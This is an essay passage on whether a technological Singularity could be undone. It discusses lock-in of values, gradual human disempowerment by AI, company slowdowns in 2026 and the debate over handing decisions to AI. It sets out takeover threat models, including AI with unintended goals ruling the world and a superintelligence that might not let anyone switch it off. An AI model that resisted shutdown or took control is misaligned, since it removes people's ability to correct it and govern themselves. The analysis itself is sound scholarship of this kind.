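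Such an institution could survive an asteroid or a supervolcano that darkened the sky for years, because its power stations wouldn't have to depend on sunlight. In a billion years or so, it would have to leave Earth as the Sun grew hotter. An encounter with aliens, the exhaustion of usable energy, or some event in the wider universe that nobody has predicted could still end it. It is also unclear whether a computer attack could spread through a world with so much central control.

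This shows at most that lock-in is feasible. It depends on whether people can give an AI the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. The three think this problem is probably solvable with enough time and effort, because a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods. If people fail to solve it but keep building more capable systems, they expect AI with unintended goals to rule the world, which humans would find no easier to reverse.

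They also give a reason to expect lock-in eventually. If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will almost certainly enter one at some point. At one chance in a thousand per year, the cumulative probability passes 63 per cent after a thousand years and 99 per cent after five thousand. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that such states exist, so the case for lock-in still depends on the three steps above.

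Lock-in of this kind needn't be sudden. A government could make itself secure for a few decades, then use those decades to make itself secure for centuries, and there might be no date on which its values became permanent. Lock-in also needn't fix everything, since an institution could be stable against every kind of change except a democratic vote.

### A permanent change without an event

Humans might also lose control for good without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well mainly because they can't run without people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reasons to educate people and listen to them. Even a dictatorship needs human guards, who may refuse an order.

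AI that can do these jobs would weaken all of those reasons at once. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on taxes and are often less responsive to their citizens. This could happen without any AI seizing power. Companies would hand over work to AI because their rivals had done so, and each system might do just what its owner asked.

People could reverse any one of these changes, at least at first, but later changes would remove the means of doing so, as four examples based on the paper show.

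| Change | How people could reverse it | What makes this harder later |
|---|---|---|
| A company replaces its accountants with AI | It hires accountants again | Young people no longer train as accountants, and rivals that kept the AI charge less |
| Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages | Voters elect a government that restores human jobs | The government no longer needs its voters' money or work |
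| AI takes over policing and defence | The state recruits human officers | Nobody in the security forces can refuse an order, and the state can stop protests before they start |
| People get their news, advice and company from AI | They turn back to one another | Anyone campaigning for this has to reach people through AI |

The change as a whole could then be practically irreversible in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense. A single company that went back to human staff would go bankrupt, and a single country that did so would fall behind its rivals. Everyone might still manage it together, but people normally act together through governments, markets and public opinion, which they would have lost control of. Some remedies could also make the problem worse. If governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would go hungry, but people would rely on a state that no longer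 needed them.

In the milder version, people are richer than today but own a shrinking share of the economy and decide very little, much like Hanson's retired humans. In the harsher version, AI companies outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live, and they are closer to Stross's refugees. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

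They call the loss "effectively irreversible" because past regimes, however terrible, depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet their people's basic needs. This is a good reason to think that AI-dominated systems would not collapse for that reason, but they might collapse for others. Even then, humans might not regain power, because it might pass to other AI systems.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts like this include feedback that strengthens the trend but leave out feedback that would weaken it, such as people noticing what is happening to them, arguing about it and organising. He expects conflict that could make the path branch or even reverse. He borrows the image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

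He also thinks that expecting a Singularity could cause a break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", before any Singularity arrives. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, a country that expected its rival to gain permanent control of the world might go to war to prevent it. Politics could therefore change suddenly even if technology changed gradually.

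Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to accept disempowerment without resisting, though Kulveit and his co-authors did consider whether people would notice and resist. Timing matters a great deal, because a strike works only while employers need workers, and refusing to pay tax works only while the government needs the money. Resistance makes the world less likely to reach a point of no return, but it doesn't show that no such point exists.

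### Reasons to doubt that anything would be permanent

Competition makes it harder for one institution to lock in its values, because that institution must first beat or absorb its rivals, but competition also causes gradual disempowerment. At present no AI developer is close to dominance. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A lead that short could decide the outcome only in a very fast takeoff.

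Yet rivalry could become permanent too. If independent groups set off for distant stars in different directions, no later agreement could reach all of them, and nobody could form a singleton. Hanson describes such a future, in which colonists vary and those who spread fastest prevail. Values would keep changing, but the people left behind could not call the colonists back.

Drifting values are a harder problem for the lock-in argument. Majority voting protects a stored goal against damage, but it can't stop a mind from reinterpreting the goal after learning something new. Suppose an institution exists to protect people, and engineers then learn to copy minds. It has to decide whether copies are people, and its original instructions may not settle the matter. Finnveden and colleagues accept that they can't rule out every source of drift. The remedies they suggest, such as constant resetting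 or a ban on new ideas, would make an institution less capable. An institution could tolerate this if it had no rivals, but probably not if it had to compete, so competition and drift together are a more serious objection than either alone.

The posthuman order might also collapse, a possibility Vinge took seriously. But a collapse is different from a reversal, because it wouldn't bring back a species that the order had wiped out.

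People living under such a regime couldn't easily tell that it was permanent, either. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution's risk of ending in any given year must be no more than about 1 in 1.4 million. Surviving a century would show only that the yearly risk is probably below 3 per cent. People could be confident of the much lower figure only by understanding how the institution worked. Extinction is the exception, because people can be fairly sure that a species won't return by itself.

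Some people who take lock-in seriously admit how uncertain it is. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes, 2021), Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this may be the most important century in history, called his own discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is far more thorough, but it expresses somewhat less certainty about keeping AI loyal than about storing goals and defending an institution. Leaving aliens aside, it gives better-than-even odds that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

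### Stopping is different from undoing

People who doubt they could undo a Singularity may still hope to stop or delay it. Vinge thought competition made this impossible, since a ban would only let somebody else reach it first. In 2026 AI companies began to talk about slowing down, and Anthropic delayed its next model.

In September 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried) reported that OpenAI wanted a slowdown. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) described an industry split over whether to coordinate one.

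Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the decision, and he called six weeks very substantial in such a close race.

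Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. He hopes that slowing down might provide an extra year or two. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The takeoff model relies on many uncertain assumptions, but the delay from a 60-day wait would have to be about three times the estimate to reach even one year.

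Anthropic's delay suggests that a company in a race can sometimes hold back. It hardly tests Vinge's claim, though, because a company with a lead of a few months can wait six weeks without losing that lead. A better test would be a pause longer than the lead, which nobody has tried. Amodei gives much the same reason as Vinge for not trying. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

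The AI Futures Project calls Amodei's essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough" (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, because it thinks making superintelligence safe could take many years. According to a statement quoted on the group's blog, the American government could already make American companies slow down with very little preparation. That would address competition within the United States, but only an agreement could address competition between countries. In July, the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 but accepted part of Vinge's claim, saying that people could slow its development but not prevent it (Axios, 2026, *First look*).

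A pause is also much easier to reverse than a launch. Anthropic can start its delayed training whenever it chooses, while a superintelligence might not let anyone switch it off. In a paper on when to build superintelligence, Bostrom observes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose an indefinite treaty against building it, still seem to want someone to build it eventually. The difference in reversibility is a reason to wait when in doubt, but waiting also does permanent harm, because people who die of a disease that a superintelligence could have cured won't benefit when it arrives.

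### Handing over decisions

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, a choice that might be irreversible. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some people at Anthropic expect humanity to do this, and think that in many cases it should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, 2026).

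Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes his demand that AI remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. All three executives therefore publicly rejected handing control to AI, and their dispute was partly about what Anthropic's staff believe.

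A handover of power is irreversible if people can't take the power back. A passenger can take the wheel of a self-driving car, at least while people still learn to drive. Amodei's condition would work the same way, because voters could withdraw powers they had given to an AI. But it may not be possible to keep governing separate from completing tasks. A government could give AI one task after another, such as drafting its laws, advising its ministers and running its police, without ever deciding to hand over power. Elections would go on, and voters might not find out that they could no longer change anything until they tried.
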